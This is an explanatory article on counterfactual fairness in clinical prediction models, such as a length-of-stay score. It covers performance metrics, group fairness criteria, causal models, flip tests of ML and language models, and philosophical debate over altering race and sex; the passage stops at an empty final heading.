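# Counterfactual fairness as a regularisation constraint in clinical prediction models

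## Clinical risk models, sensitive attributes and causal models

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will later have an event such as a heart attack or a return to hospital. Counterfactual fairness requires that a patient's predicted risk be the same as it would have been if a sensitive attribute (a recorded characteristic such as race, sex or age) had been different and everything it causes had changed accordingly. Developers who want a model to come close to this condition usually add a penalty for violations when they fit the model to past records.

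In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI integrated with their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or how their health would change.

### A score for long hospital stays

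In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict whether a patient would stay in hospital for seven days or longer, using the records of 129,633 adults from Stanford's hospitals. The model makes its prediction at 11:59 pm on the night of admission. Its input has 368,117 items. Nearly all are yes-or-no entries for whether a given diagnosis, procedure order, prescription, laboratory order or type of visit had appeared in the patient's record before that time, and the rest are demographic details. The input excludes doctors' notes and numerical test results, so it shows that a kidney test was ordered but not what the test found. The output is one number between 0 and 1. In the cohort as a whole, 20.1% of patients stayed a week or more. The rate was 16.7% for women and 24.5% for men, and 20.4% for white patients and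 23.9% for Black patients.

A risk score affects a patient only if someone acts on it. Usually the hospital picks a threshold and flags patients who score at or above it. When the model predicts a long stay, the natural response is discharge planning, in which a case manager starts early to arrange what the patient will need after leaving.

If the score is too low, nobody looks for a rehabilitation place until the day the patient needs it, and the patient waits in a hospital bed. *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, a study of discharge-date prediction, lists hospital-acquired infections, pressure ulcers and poor nutrition among the dangers of long stays, and adds that emergency patients need the beds. If the score is too high, the case manager spends scarce hours on someone who would have gone home on time anyway. A team that reads the flag as a reason to hurry may also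 send the patient home too soon, a risk that *Finding the best trade-off between performance and interpretability* raises for efforts to shorten stays in general. Pfohl and colleagues describe similar harms in treatment, where under-prediction leaves disease poorly managed and over-prediction brings the costs and side effects of unnecessary care. All of this assumes that early warning helps, which is not certain. Rinaldi, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Associated With Prolonged Length of Stay in Adult Clinical Admissions*, hold that only prospective studies can show whether building early clinical measures into hospital workflows improves outcomes.

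The threshold reflects how the hospital weighs one error against the other. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who perform extensive surgery whenever the estimated risk is 10% or more accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

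### AUROC, Brier score and calibration

Of five hypothetical patients, two will stay a week or longer, and the model gives them risks of 0.7 and 0.3. The other three will leave sooner, and the model gives them risks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it. Here the model orders five of the six such pairs correctly. The exception is the pair in which the long-stay patient scores 0.3 and the short-stay patient scores 0.4. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

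The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a long stay as 1 and a short one as 0. Lower is better. For these five patients it is (0.09 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 5, or about 0.16. Because the score depends on how common the outcome is, it should be compared with a baseline. Predicting the group's average risk of 0.4 for all five patients would give a score of 0.24.

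Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the frequency of the outcome. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should stay a week or more. Halving all five predictions does not change the ranking, so the AUROC stays at 0.83, but the model then badly understates everyone's risk. Its Brier score rises to 0.24, no better than predicting the average risk for every patient. Real models can also rank patients well while misstating their risk. When Van Calster and colleagues applied ADNEX to 894 women outside its original data, its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

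Before any fairness penalty, the Stanford model had an AUROC of 0.851 and a Brier score of 0.115. Predicting 20.1% for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.161.

### Unawareness, demographic parity and equalized odds

The simplest proposal for making a model fair is unawareness, which means leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs. In UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*, the physician Marshall Chin describes a case that shows why this is rarely enough. The hospital's analysts wanted to find patients who were likely to go home early, so that case managers could remove the last obstacles to discharge. Adding the patient's ZIP code made the model more accurate. But patients from poor or mainly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have steered case managers towards richer, whiter patients. This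 could happen even without race as an input, because the ZIP code carried much of the same information.

The analysts caught the problem themselves. The predictions had become more accurate, and the harm lay in how the hospital planned to use them. If the hospital had assigned case managers to the patients with the longest expected stays, using ZIP code would have shifted help in the opposite direction.

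Two further definitions concern the model's results instead of its inputs. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same proportion of each group. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates (the share of long-stay patients whom the model flags) and equal false positive rates (the share of short-stay patients whom it flags). The table gives invented counts for 100 women and 100 men under two ways of turning the same score into flags.

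| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who stay 7+ days | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| **One threshold for everyone** | | |
| Flags among long stays | 15 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Flags among short stays | 20 (25%) | 15 (25%) |
| All flags | 35 | 45 |
| **Separate thresholds by sex** | | |
| Flags among long stays | 16 (80%) | 28 (70%) |
| Flags among short stays | 24 (30%) | 12 (20%) |
| All flags | 40 | 40 |

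The model uses one threshold for all patients and does not take sex as an input. It satisfies unawareness and equalized odds but fails demographic parity, because it flags 35 women and 45 men. Lowering the threshold for women and raising it for men, so that the model flags 40 of each, satisfies demographic parity but violates equalized odds. It also violates unawareness, because the hospital must now know the patient's sex to apply the rule.

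The conflict is not an accident of these numbers. If a fraction p of a group has long stays, the share of the group that the model flags is

true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p).

If both rates are the same for women and men but p differs, the shares can match only if the two rates are equal, in which case a flag carries no information about the outcome. The one-threshold rule also makes flags less reliable for women. They are right for 15 of the 35 women flagged (43%) and 30 of the 45 men flagged (67%). Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, warn that clinicians may learn to ignore alerts for a group in which the alerts are more often wrong.

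Researchers disagree about which definition of fairness suits a clinical score. Pfohl and colleagues argue against demographic parity for predicting adverse events because it would rule out even a perfect model whenever the outcome is more common in one group. For example, a perfect long-stay model at Stanford would flag 16.7% of women and 24.5% of men. Rajkomar and colleagues, however, describe a case in which the records are wrong. If doctors have referred too few Black women with chest pain for cardiac catheterisation, a model that accurately reproduces those decisions will also refer too few, and equal referral rates may be the better target. They also point out that a developer can achieve equalized odds by making the model worse for the group it serves best. The argument against demographic parity is sound only if the recorded outcome can be trusted. Length of stay is easy to measure,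 but it reflects how a hospital treated its patients as well as how ill they were.

Both definitions also concern averages, so a model can have identical error rates for women and men while treating particular women much worse than it would if they were men. Researchers therefore developed criteria that compare each patient with a counterfactual version of the same patient.

Articles on clinical risk models seldom report any of these measures. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 highly cited articles, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, though some compared AUROC between groups. Of the 24 articles with data on race or ethnicity, only six stated that patients had reported it themselves. The review covers two diseases and deliberately selects prominent papers, so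 its results do not give a rate for the whole field. A separate search by the same team found five newer models whose evaluations centred on fairness metrics. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, by contrast, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said that they had checked at least some of their models for bias. This is compatible with the review, since a hospital can check for bias without publishing anything, and "bias" in a questionnaire may mean something looser than equalized odds.

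### Regularisation: prediction error plus a penalty

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit past records as closely as possible. The usual measure of misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, summed over patients. If the model gave a probability of 0.8 that a patient would stay a week, and the patient did, that adds 0.22 to the total. A prediction of 0.2 would have added 1.61.

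Regularisation adds a second term, so that training minimises

prediction error + λ × R.

R is a penalty that grows as the model departs from some property the developer wants, and the penalty weight λ sets how much R counts. The technique is older than research on fairness. Statisticians commonly penalise large coefficients so that a model with many inputs does not fit chance patterns. *Hospital Length of Stay Prediction for Planned Admissions*, a Korean study of 137,437 admissions that also takes seven days as its main cut-off, uses a penalty of this kind (the lasso) to choose among its inputs. To make a model fairer, the developer uses a measure of unfairness as R.

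Suppose one candidate model has a prediction error of 0.35 and a penalty of 0.10, while a fairer one has an error of 0.36 and a penalty of 0.02. Training favours the model with the lower total of error plus λ times penalty. When λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.360 and 0.362, so the more accurate model is chosen. When λ is 1, they are 0.45 and 0.38, so the fairer one is chosen. The preference switches at λ = 0.125, where the extra error of 0.01 equals λ times the 0.08 reduction in penalty.

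With a hard constraint, the developer instead fixes a limit, say R no greater than 0.01, and training may consider only models within it. This would exclude both candidates above, however accurate they were. A penalty doesn't exclude any model, and it leaves some unfairness in place whenever removing it would increase the prediction error by more than it reduced the λ-weighted penalty. A developer who uses a penalty therefore has to try several values of λ and measure the unfairness that remains. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained models at ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10. The penalties typically reduced the disparity they targeted, but not always. In one model of readmission within 30 days, the difference between the sexes in predictions for patients who were readmitted was slightly larger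 at the highest weight (0.0069) than with no penalty (0.0056).

### Causal graphs and structural equations

A developer needs some account of what race affects before they can say what a patient's record would have looked like had the patient's race been different. A causal graph gives this account by showing each variable as a point, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first is a direct cause of the second.

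In a small causal graph for the long-stay case, an arrow runs from race to neighbourhood, because zoning laws and discrimination in mortgage lending have shaped where Black Americans live, a history that Rajkomar and colleagues recount. Neighbourhood has arrows to the ZIP code in the record and to the wait for home care, since agencies are scarcer in some districts. The wait has an arrow to length of stay. Severity of illness, which no one observes directly, has arrows to the blood tests and to length of stay.

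The descendants of race are all the variables reached by following arrows forward from it: neighbourhood, ZIP code, the wait and the length of stay. Neighbourhood and the wait are also mediators, because race affects the length of stay through them. ZIP code is not a mediator, because no arrows lead out of it. Blood tests are neither descendants of race nor mediators.

A structural causal model turns the graph into equations, one for each variable that has causes in it. Let N be 1 in a neighbourhood with few home-care agencies and 0 elsewhere. Two of the equations, in days, might be

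wait = 1 + 2N + U₁

stay = 3 + wait + U₂

U₁ and U₂ are background variables, unobserved facts about the patient that the model treats as not caused by race. U₁ could be luck in finding an agency, and U₂ is severity. A patient with N = 1, U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 2 waits four days and stays for nine days.

These equations describe causation in one direction only, unlike equations in ordinary algebra. If the hospital hired its own home-care nurses and cut the wait to zero, the second equation would give a stay of five days. Changing the ZIP code in the patient's file would leave the stay at nine days, even though ZIP code is correlated with length of stay in the data and would make a purely statistical model more accurate.

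The arrows in a causal graph are assumptions that patient records alone generally cannot verify. If poor access to doctors means that Black patients arrive sicker, the graph needs an arrow from race to severity. Severity is then no longer a background variable, and the blood tests become descendants of race. For their long-stay model, Pfohl and colleagues assumed a much coarser graph, in which the sensitive attribute and a set of background variables both point to the entire medical record and to the outcome. Every diagnosis, prescription and laboratory order is then a descendant of the attribute. Discarding all descendants for the sake of fairness would leave almost nothing to predict from, so developers usually keep the record and penalise the model instead.

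## What it means for a prediction to stay the same

A penalty needs an exact statement of the condition whose violation it measures. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, expressed the condition as an equation. In clinical terms, a model is counterfactually fair if, for every patient, every prediction y and every other value a′ that the sensitive attribute could take,

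P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

- A is the sensitive attribute. The patient's actual value is a, and a′ is the alternative.
- X is the rest of the record, and x is what it contains for this patient.
- U stands for the background variables.
- Ŷ is the model's prediction.
- The subscript A←a′ is an instruction to set A to a′ in the structural causal model and let everything that A affects change with it, including the model's inputs.
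- The bar means "given", so both sides are probabilities given this patient's actual record.

The right-hand side describes the same patient as they would have been with a different value of A, not the people who actually belong to group a′.

### Three steps and a worked example

Kusner and colleagues calculate the right-hand side using a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step, abduction, infers the background variables from the patient's record. The second, action, replaces the patient's value of A with the alternative. The third, prediction, recomputes everything that A affects, with the background variables held fixed.

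Let U be the true severity of an illness and X the number of recorded visits, with X = U − A. Members of group 1 (A = 1) therefore have one fewer visit than equally ill members of group 0 (A = 0), perhaps because their clinics are further away. Suppose a patient in group 1 has two recorded visits. Abduction gives a severity of U = 2 + 1 = 3, action sets A to 0, and prediction gives the counterfactual patient X = 3 − 0 = 3 visits.

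The table compares two models on this patient. It also shows an attribute flip, which changes A in the model's input and leaves the two visits unchanged.

| Model | Actual patient (A = 1, X = 2) | Counterfactual patient (A = 0, X = 3) | Attribute flip (A = 0, X = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = X | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| h = X + A | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The first model never uses A, so it satisfies unawareness, but it is unfair because it gives the patient a lower score than an equally ill member of group 0 would receive. The second model uses A to correct for the missing visit and is counterfactually fair.

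An attribute flip wrongly passes the unfair model, whose prediction stays at 2, and wrongly fails the fair one, whose prediction drops from 3 to 2. A record with A = 0 and X = 2 belongs to someone with a severity of 2, so the flip compares the patient with someone who is less ill. For the same reason, a counterfactually fair model may give different scores to two real patients with the same number of visits.

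Kusner and colleagues describe a similar case in car insurance, in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer who predicts accidents from car colour alone overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, ordinary regression on both colour and race removes the problem, because the weight on race cancels the effect of race on colour. In the visits example, regression on X and A would likewise give X + A without a fairness penalty, as long as the outcome depended only on severity.

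Adding the sensitive attribute to the inputs would fail if the attribute affected the outcome in some other way. Suppose that members of group 1 also stay in hospital one day longer at equal severity, so that the outcome is U + A. Regression then gives X + 2A, which predicts 4 for the patient and 3 for the counterfactual patient. Neither adding the attribute nor leaving it out is therefore a general remedy.

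The example is also unusually simple, because U can be determined exactly from the record. If members of group 1 instead missed some of the visits they needed, at random, two recorded visits could mean two, three, four or more needed ones, and abduction would assign a probability to each possibility. This is why the definition compares probabilities. A model that computes a single score from the record would have to give every one of these counterfactual patients the same score as the actual patient. Since a patient in group 1 with no recorded visits might have needed any number, only a model that gives everyone the same score can satisfy the definition exactly. Under this kind of uncertainty, a developer who wants a useful model can only aim for a small gap between actual and counterfactual predictions, which is the purpose of a penalty.

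Kusner and colleagues reject requiring only that the average prediction stay the same when A changes for everybody. A model could meet that requirement while treating half the population much worse because of A and the other half much better.

### Predicting from what the attribute does not affect

The most direct way to satisfy the definition of Kusner and colleagues is to make the model a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. They prove in a lemma that any such model is counterfactually fair. Setting A to another value changes only the variables downstream of it, so all other variables, and anything computed from them, keep their values. The background variables U are not descendants of A by definition, so any function of U is fair.

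A model can be fair without meeting the lemma's condition. For example, X + A uses both the attribute and one of its descendants, but it is fair because the two effects of A cancel. Kusner and colleagues warn that such cancellation will not happen in general.

The definition also allows a model for newborns to use the mother's race and still count as fair with respect to the child's, because the mother's race is a cause of the child's race and not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues reply that the fault would lie in the choice of sensitive attributes, and that anyone who treats race as sensitive should treat the mother's race as sensitive too.

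Few variables in a health record meet the lemma's condition. A diagnosis is recorded only if the patient reached a clinic, described the symptoms, and met a clinician who took them seriously and ordered the right test. Race or sex may affect each of these steps. The admission date might meet the condition, but it isn't enough on its own to predict a long stay.

Kusner and colleagues faced the same problem outside medicine when they used a survey of 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected both the earlier grades and the exam score, so they could not use any of these inputs directly and had to estimate background variables instead. One version assumed an unobserved "knowledge" variable that influences all the scores. Another used the part of each student's scores that race and sex did not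 predict. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, was 0.873 for a model with every input, 0.894 for one without race and sex, 0.929 for the knowledge version and 0.918 for the version using the unpredicted part of the scores. The loss of accuracy was small, but the last two models are fair only if the assumed causal models are right.

Later methods keep the descendants and use the counterfactual record directly. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one that combines a patient's factual and counterfactual predictions, weighting each by how common that value of the attribute is. If the two groups in the visits example are equally large, combining the predictions of the unfair model h = X gives the average of 2 and 3. This score is 2.5 whichever record the calculation starts from, so it is fair. The method solves the problem of having too few variables,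 but it requires a correct counterfactual record for every patient at the time of prediction. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, calls counterfactual fairness hard to enforce in health records because the causal graph is rarely known.

### Individual equalized counterfactual odds

If severity has the same distribution in both groups, so do the predictions of the fair model in the visits example, because it predicts U. The model therefore satisfies demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues show that this holds whenever the record determines the background variables the model uses and those variables are independent of A. Under these conditions, an objection to demographic parity also applies to counterfactual fairness.

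The objection that Pfohl and colleagues raise to demographic parity in risk prediction starts from what a patient gains from a prediction. They write the expected benefit as

1 − α₀ × P(flag | no event) × P(no event) − α₁ × P(no flag | event) × P(event),

where α₀ is the cost of a false alarm and α₁ the cost of a missed event. Take a patient with a 25% risk of a long stay, a model that flags 20% of short stays and misses 30% of long ones, and costs of 0.2 and 0.8. The benefit is 1 − 0.03 − 0.06 = 0.91. A perfect model would give every patient a benefit of 1.

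On this view, a model is fair if it benefits groups equally, both among patients who have the event and among those who do not. Among patients who have the event, the benefit is 1 − α₁m, where m is the share the model misses, so equal benefit requires equal miss rates. Among patients who do not have the event, it requires equal false alarm rates. Together, these two requirements are called equalized odds. A perfect model always satisfies them, even when it violates demographic parity.

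A perfect model also violates the original definition of counterfactual fairness if A affects the outcome. Kusner and colleagues accept this willingly. In discussing loans, they suggest that one group's higher default rate may arise because society punishes people for something beyond their control. In their view, a fair lender should predict only the part of the outcome that A does not cause.

Pfohl and colleagues wanted a criterion that applies to individuals but still allows accurate prediction of a real difference in outcomes. Their criterion, individual equalized counterfactual odds, requires that

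P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) | X = x, Y_{A←a} = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) | X = x, Y_{A←a′} = y, A = a).

Y is the outcome, and y is now one of its values, such as a long stay. Y_{A←a} is the actual patient's outcome, and Y_{A←a′} is the outcome the counterfactual patient would have had. Pfohl and colleagues read the equation as requiring equal predictions when the two outcomes are the same.

The home-care equations from the previous section show the difference. In those equations, living in a neighbourhood with few agencies adds two days to the stay. Suppose three patients live in such neighbourhoods, but each would have lived in a better-served one had their race been different.

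| Patient | Actual stay | Counterfactual stay | 2017 definition | Individual equalized counterfactual odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 days (long) | 7 days (long) | Predictions must match | Predictions must match |
| Second | 8 days (long) | 6 days (short) | Predictions must match | Predictions may differ |
| Third | 6 days (short) | 4 days (short) | Predictions must match | Predictions must match |

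The two criteria differ only for the second patient. The 2017 definition requires the model to give the eight-day and six-day versions of this patient the same risk, so its prediction cannot be right for both. Pfohl and colleagues' criterion would let the model predict a long stay for the actual patient, who needs someone to arrange home care early.

But the two extra days come from a shortage of agencies in the places where Black patients are more likely to live, and the weaker criterion allows that shortage to affect the score. As at UChicago Medicine, whether this harms the patient depends on which patients the case managers see first.

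Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on the benefit they assume. If every patient would like to be flagged, whatever their outcome, as might be the case if a flag brought a free home visit, demographic parity is the appropriate group criterion, and the 2017 definition gives the patient and the counterfactual patient equal benefit. If clinicians have little time and start to ignore alerts, it may matter more that a flag is equally reliable in every group. The formula for benefit also does not account for patients' own preferences, differences in how well treatment works, or outcomes that past discrimination has distorted.

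For a model that computes its prediction from the record, individual equalized counterfactual odds is weaker than counterfactual fairness because it contains an extra condition. If the prediction matches for every possible counterfactual patient, it also matches for those with a particular outcome, but the second patient in the table shows that the reverse is not always true. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) instead calls it a stronger version of counterfactual fairness because of the extra condition. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) uses a similar name, "counterfactual equalized odds", for a group criterion based on the outcome patients would have had without treatment.

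However, the weaker criterion requires more of the causal model. A developer must know both what the counterfactual patient's record would have contained and how long that patient would have stayed in hospital, and no hospital can observe either.

### Tests that change only the label

Many clinical evaluations use an attribute flip instead of a causal model. Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, cite the 2017 definition for their individual-level test, but they carried out a flip. They used 173,856 visits to one hospital's emergency department between 2019 and 2021, all by adults whom triage nurses had placed in the middle of five urgency levels. Their model, which combines many decision trees, predicted whether a patient would wait 30 minutes or more for a room after triage. About 48% did, and the model's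 AUROC was 0.81.

The model missed 24% of the long waits among men and 18% among women. It missed 24% among white patients and 15% among Hispanic patients. Wang and colleagues then changed women to men, Black patients to white, Hispanic patients to white, and uninsured patients to insured, one change at a time, and kept every other input the same. Their table shows the same accuracy (75%), AUROC (0.81) and share of long waits missed (21%) after each change as before, though they describe the miss rates as improved.

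These figures provide little information about individual patients. If a flip turned 500 correct warnings into misses and 500 misses into correct warnings, the miss rate would not change, even though 1,000 patients would have received a different prediction. A test of individual fairness should report how many predictions changed and by how much.

A second problem is that the test left other inputs unchanged, including the patient's language, insurance, means of arrival and whether they had a primary care doctor. A Spanish-speaking Hispanic patient relabelled as white was still recorded as a Spanish speaker. Waits were long in 56% of visits by Spanish speakers and 47% of visits by English speakers, so language could have given the model much of the information in the ethnicity label. *FlipTest* (2019) notes more generally that a model can pass this kind of test and still harm a group through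 features correlated with group membership.

Researchers also use flips to test language models, which read a description of the patient instead of a fixed list of inputs. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, took the records of 205 real emergency patients and dropped those with mostly missing data. They wrote 12 versions of each remaining case, differing only in the patient's stated sex and race, for a total of 2,280 versions. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 assigned each version an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

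Some of the differences were large. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, placing the women about two-thirds of a level ahead for the same symptoms. This is the opposite of the usual disparities in health care, and Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused it. When they had the model reason step by step, the averages moved closer together, to 2.51 and 2.74. o3-mini, a model trained to reason, showed no significant differences.

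Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found much less. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 50 pain cases written by a clinician and six of their own. Each case appeared with eight combinations of race and sex, indicated by either a label or the patient's name. They compared each answer with the one for a white man in the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and on the clinician's cases no average difference in rated pain exceeded 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise. Six comparisons survived a more lenient correction within a single model, and in all six the Black patient received a higher pain rating or was offered an opioid more often.

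The two studies do not contradict each other, since they used different tasks and mostly different models. But Young and Matthews also measured how often the answer changes when the question stays the same, which a flip test of a language model needs as a baseline. They asked the identical question again with a new random seed. Changing the identity altered the answer only slightly more often than changing the seed did, typically by half a percentage point. Lee and colleagues set the models' randomness to its minimum and report no such baseline. Random variation is still an unlikely explanation for their largest gaps, because it would not favour the same groups across many cases.

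Small choices in a test's design can create or hide a difference. One model in the study by Young and Matthews seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Nearly all of this difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker, whose average rating was 7.67, while the other 15 names averaged between 7.73 and 7.83. In a pilot, the case description included the patient's own pain score, and the four models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Such a test would find no bias, because the models were not assessing the pain.

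If an answer reliably changes when only the label does, the model is responding to the label. This is a useful check that needs no causal graph, but it does not establish that the response is unfair. Lee and colleagues treat any change as bias because current triage guidelines have no separate rules by sex or race, but accept that sex in particular can be medically relevant. Some labels also carry information about a patient's circumstances. Omar and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. The models more often directed patients labelled as homeless towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. A doctor might reasonably hesitate to send a homeless patient away. It is harder to find a medical reason why the models recommended mental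 health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients.

If flipping the attribute does not change the prediction, the conclusion is even narrower, because a model that does not take the attribute as an input passes every flip test, as h = X does in the visits example. A flip produces the true counterfactual patient only if the attribute affects none of the model's other inputs, which is rarely plausible in health records.

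Kusner and colleagues discuss experiments that randomise the names on job applications, and interpret them as changing one aspect of race, the race that a reader perceives. Changing a name or label in a case description can be understood in the same way. It tests how information about a patient's race affects a model's prediction, but leaves out any effects race has already had on the patient's health and medical history.

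## Whether race, sex and age can be altered, and when predictions should ignore them

To apply counterfactual fairness to a Black woman's predicted length of stay, a developer has to describe what the same woman would have been like if she had been white. Some philosophers doubt that such a description makes sense. Even if it does, a hospital may have good reason to want different predictions for the two versions of her. The first problem depends on what race, sex and age are, and the second on what the prediction is for.

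### Separating race and sex from what they cause

Structural causal models assume modularity, which means that changing one equation leaves the others unchanged. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this assumption fails for sex and race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Judea Pearl's diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department and arrows from both to admission, and Pearl treats the direct arrow from sex to admission as discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that men's greater tendency to apply for mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society, rather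 than a separate event that sex causes.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Mass on Sunday is part of what Catholicism is, rather than an effect of it. Modularity would imply that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue while "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects. They add that rejecting applicants with attached earlobes would be irrational but would not be wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because nothing else in a person's life depends on their earlobes. On this view, a model that separates sex from the social practices that surround it removes the reason for protecting it.

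The home-care example has an arrow from race to neighbourhood. If living where agencies are scarce is part of being Black in an American city, that arrow is a mistake, and no equation can describe how changing only race would affect the neighbourhood.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness requires. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists hold that history and political power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that such a category can vary for one person alone. The remaining option is to treat race as an inherited physical trait, a view they call scientifically outdated. They say the definition keeps everything else about the person the same, but that describes an attribute flip better than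 it describes the definition. They also ask how anyone knows which facts about a person do not depend on race, and a developer who reads the definition correctly still has to answer that question.

Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023) defend the counterfactual in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*. They agree that it would be a mistake to ask how a female manager would have fared as a man with exactly the same traits, because the comparison must also adjust everything that follows from her sex. They argue that it is enough to consider people who share the features that group membership does not affect, without identifying the very same person in another world.

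Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects the premise that an effect of race must hold all else equal. On most accounts, membership of a racial category rests on actual or presumed descent, so it can stay fixed while other attributes vary. In Leavitt's example, a prosecutor reads arrest files. A researcher could compare the prosecutor's decisions about a Black and a white suspect both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, or about a Black suspect arrested there and a white suspect arrested on the rich and largely white Upper East Side. Both comparisons give a well-defined effect of race on the prosecutor's decision. The choice of comparison mattered in Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment on Hispanic voters, who preferred a Hispanic candidate when associated traits varied with ethnicity but showed no detectable preference when those traits were equal.

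Both comparisons also apply to a risk model, since it responds to a file as the prosecutor does. Leavitt's all-else-equal comparison becomes an attribute flip, which changes the recorded race and leaves the rest of the record as it was. The comparison in which everything varies with race becomes the difference between the groups' average predictions, which is zero under demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness falls between the two, because it lets the record change with race but holds the patient's background variables fixed.

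Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, represent race in one model and its components in a more detailed one. If a bird has learned to peck at red things, it pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. The object cannot stop being red and still be crimson. In the same way, changing someone's race means changing some of the ancestry, appearance and social position that make it up.

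This preserves the idea that race is a cause, but the components can be changed in many ways, and the effects may differ. On a CV, replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, may affect employers differently from replacing the name Greg with Jamal. Mossé and colleagues regard the choice between such changes as partly moral.

Despite these objections, a developer can still compute a counterfactual record, since any structural causal model will produce one. But the record depends on what the developer decides race includes, so two developers with the same data could decide differently and penalise different predictions.

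### Perceived race, exposure to racism and separate components

Some researchers replace race with something easier to vary, such as perceived race. According to *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, even some epidemiologists who doubt that race is a well-defined exposure accept experiments that give clinicians fictitious patients with randomly assigned races.

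For a clinical model, this substitution narrows the criterion. Changing the clinician's perception may change the diagnoses and orders that follow, but not the patient's neighbourhood or the illness she arrived with. If only the label the software receives changes, the criterion just tests whether the prediction stays the same when that label is changed and every other input is held fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people do not agree on how to perceive race. Mossé and colleagues argue that the original difficulty returns, because perceptions of race are closely tied to perceptions of names, schools and jobs.

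A second candidate is exposure to racism. In *Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research*, Bell, Blackson and colleagues (2025) criticise studies that use race as a stand-in for this exposure and estimate what would happen if Black people were white. Such studies treat white people as unexposed, although racism gives them advantages. Bell and colleagues cite the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger's view that the right comparison is with a society without racism. The criterion would then compare every patient, including white patients, with a version of themselves in that society, for which no hospital records exist.

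Loi and colleagues would rule out this comparison when the question is discrimination. They allow only "nearby" worlds, in which society works as it does now but some people belong to different groups. Without this limit, they argue, there is no obvious point at which to stop changing society, and nobody in particular could be responsible for the result. The restriction suits an audit of one hospital's model, but is much less suited to explaining why Black Americans have worse health, which is Bell and colleagues' aim.

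The last option is to vary the components of race separately. Sen and Wasow (2016) call race a "bundle of sticks", and VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), according to *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), prefer questions about factors that someone could change, such as education. In the home-care equations, moving the patient to a well-served neighbourhood shortens the stay by two days. A developer can define this change precisely, and a hospital could act on it by hiring its own nurses. The criterion then requires equal predictions across neighbourhoods, but it does not cover any effect of race through other routes.

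### Counterfactual fairness as a test for discrimination

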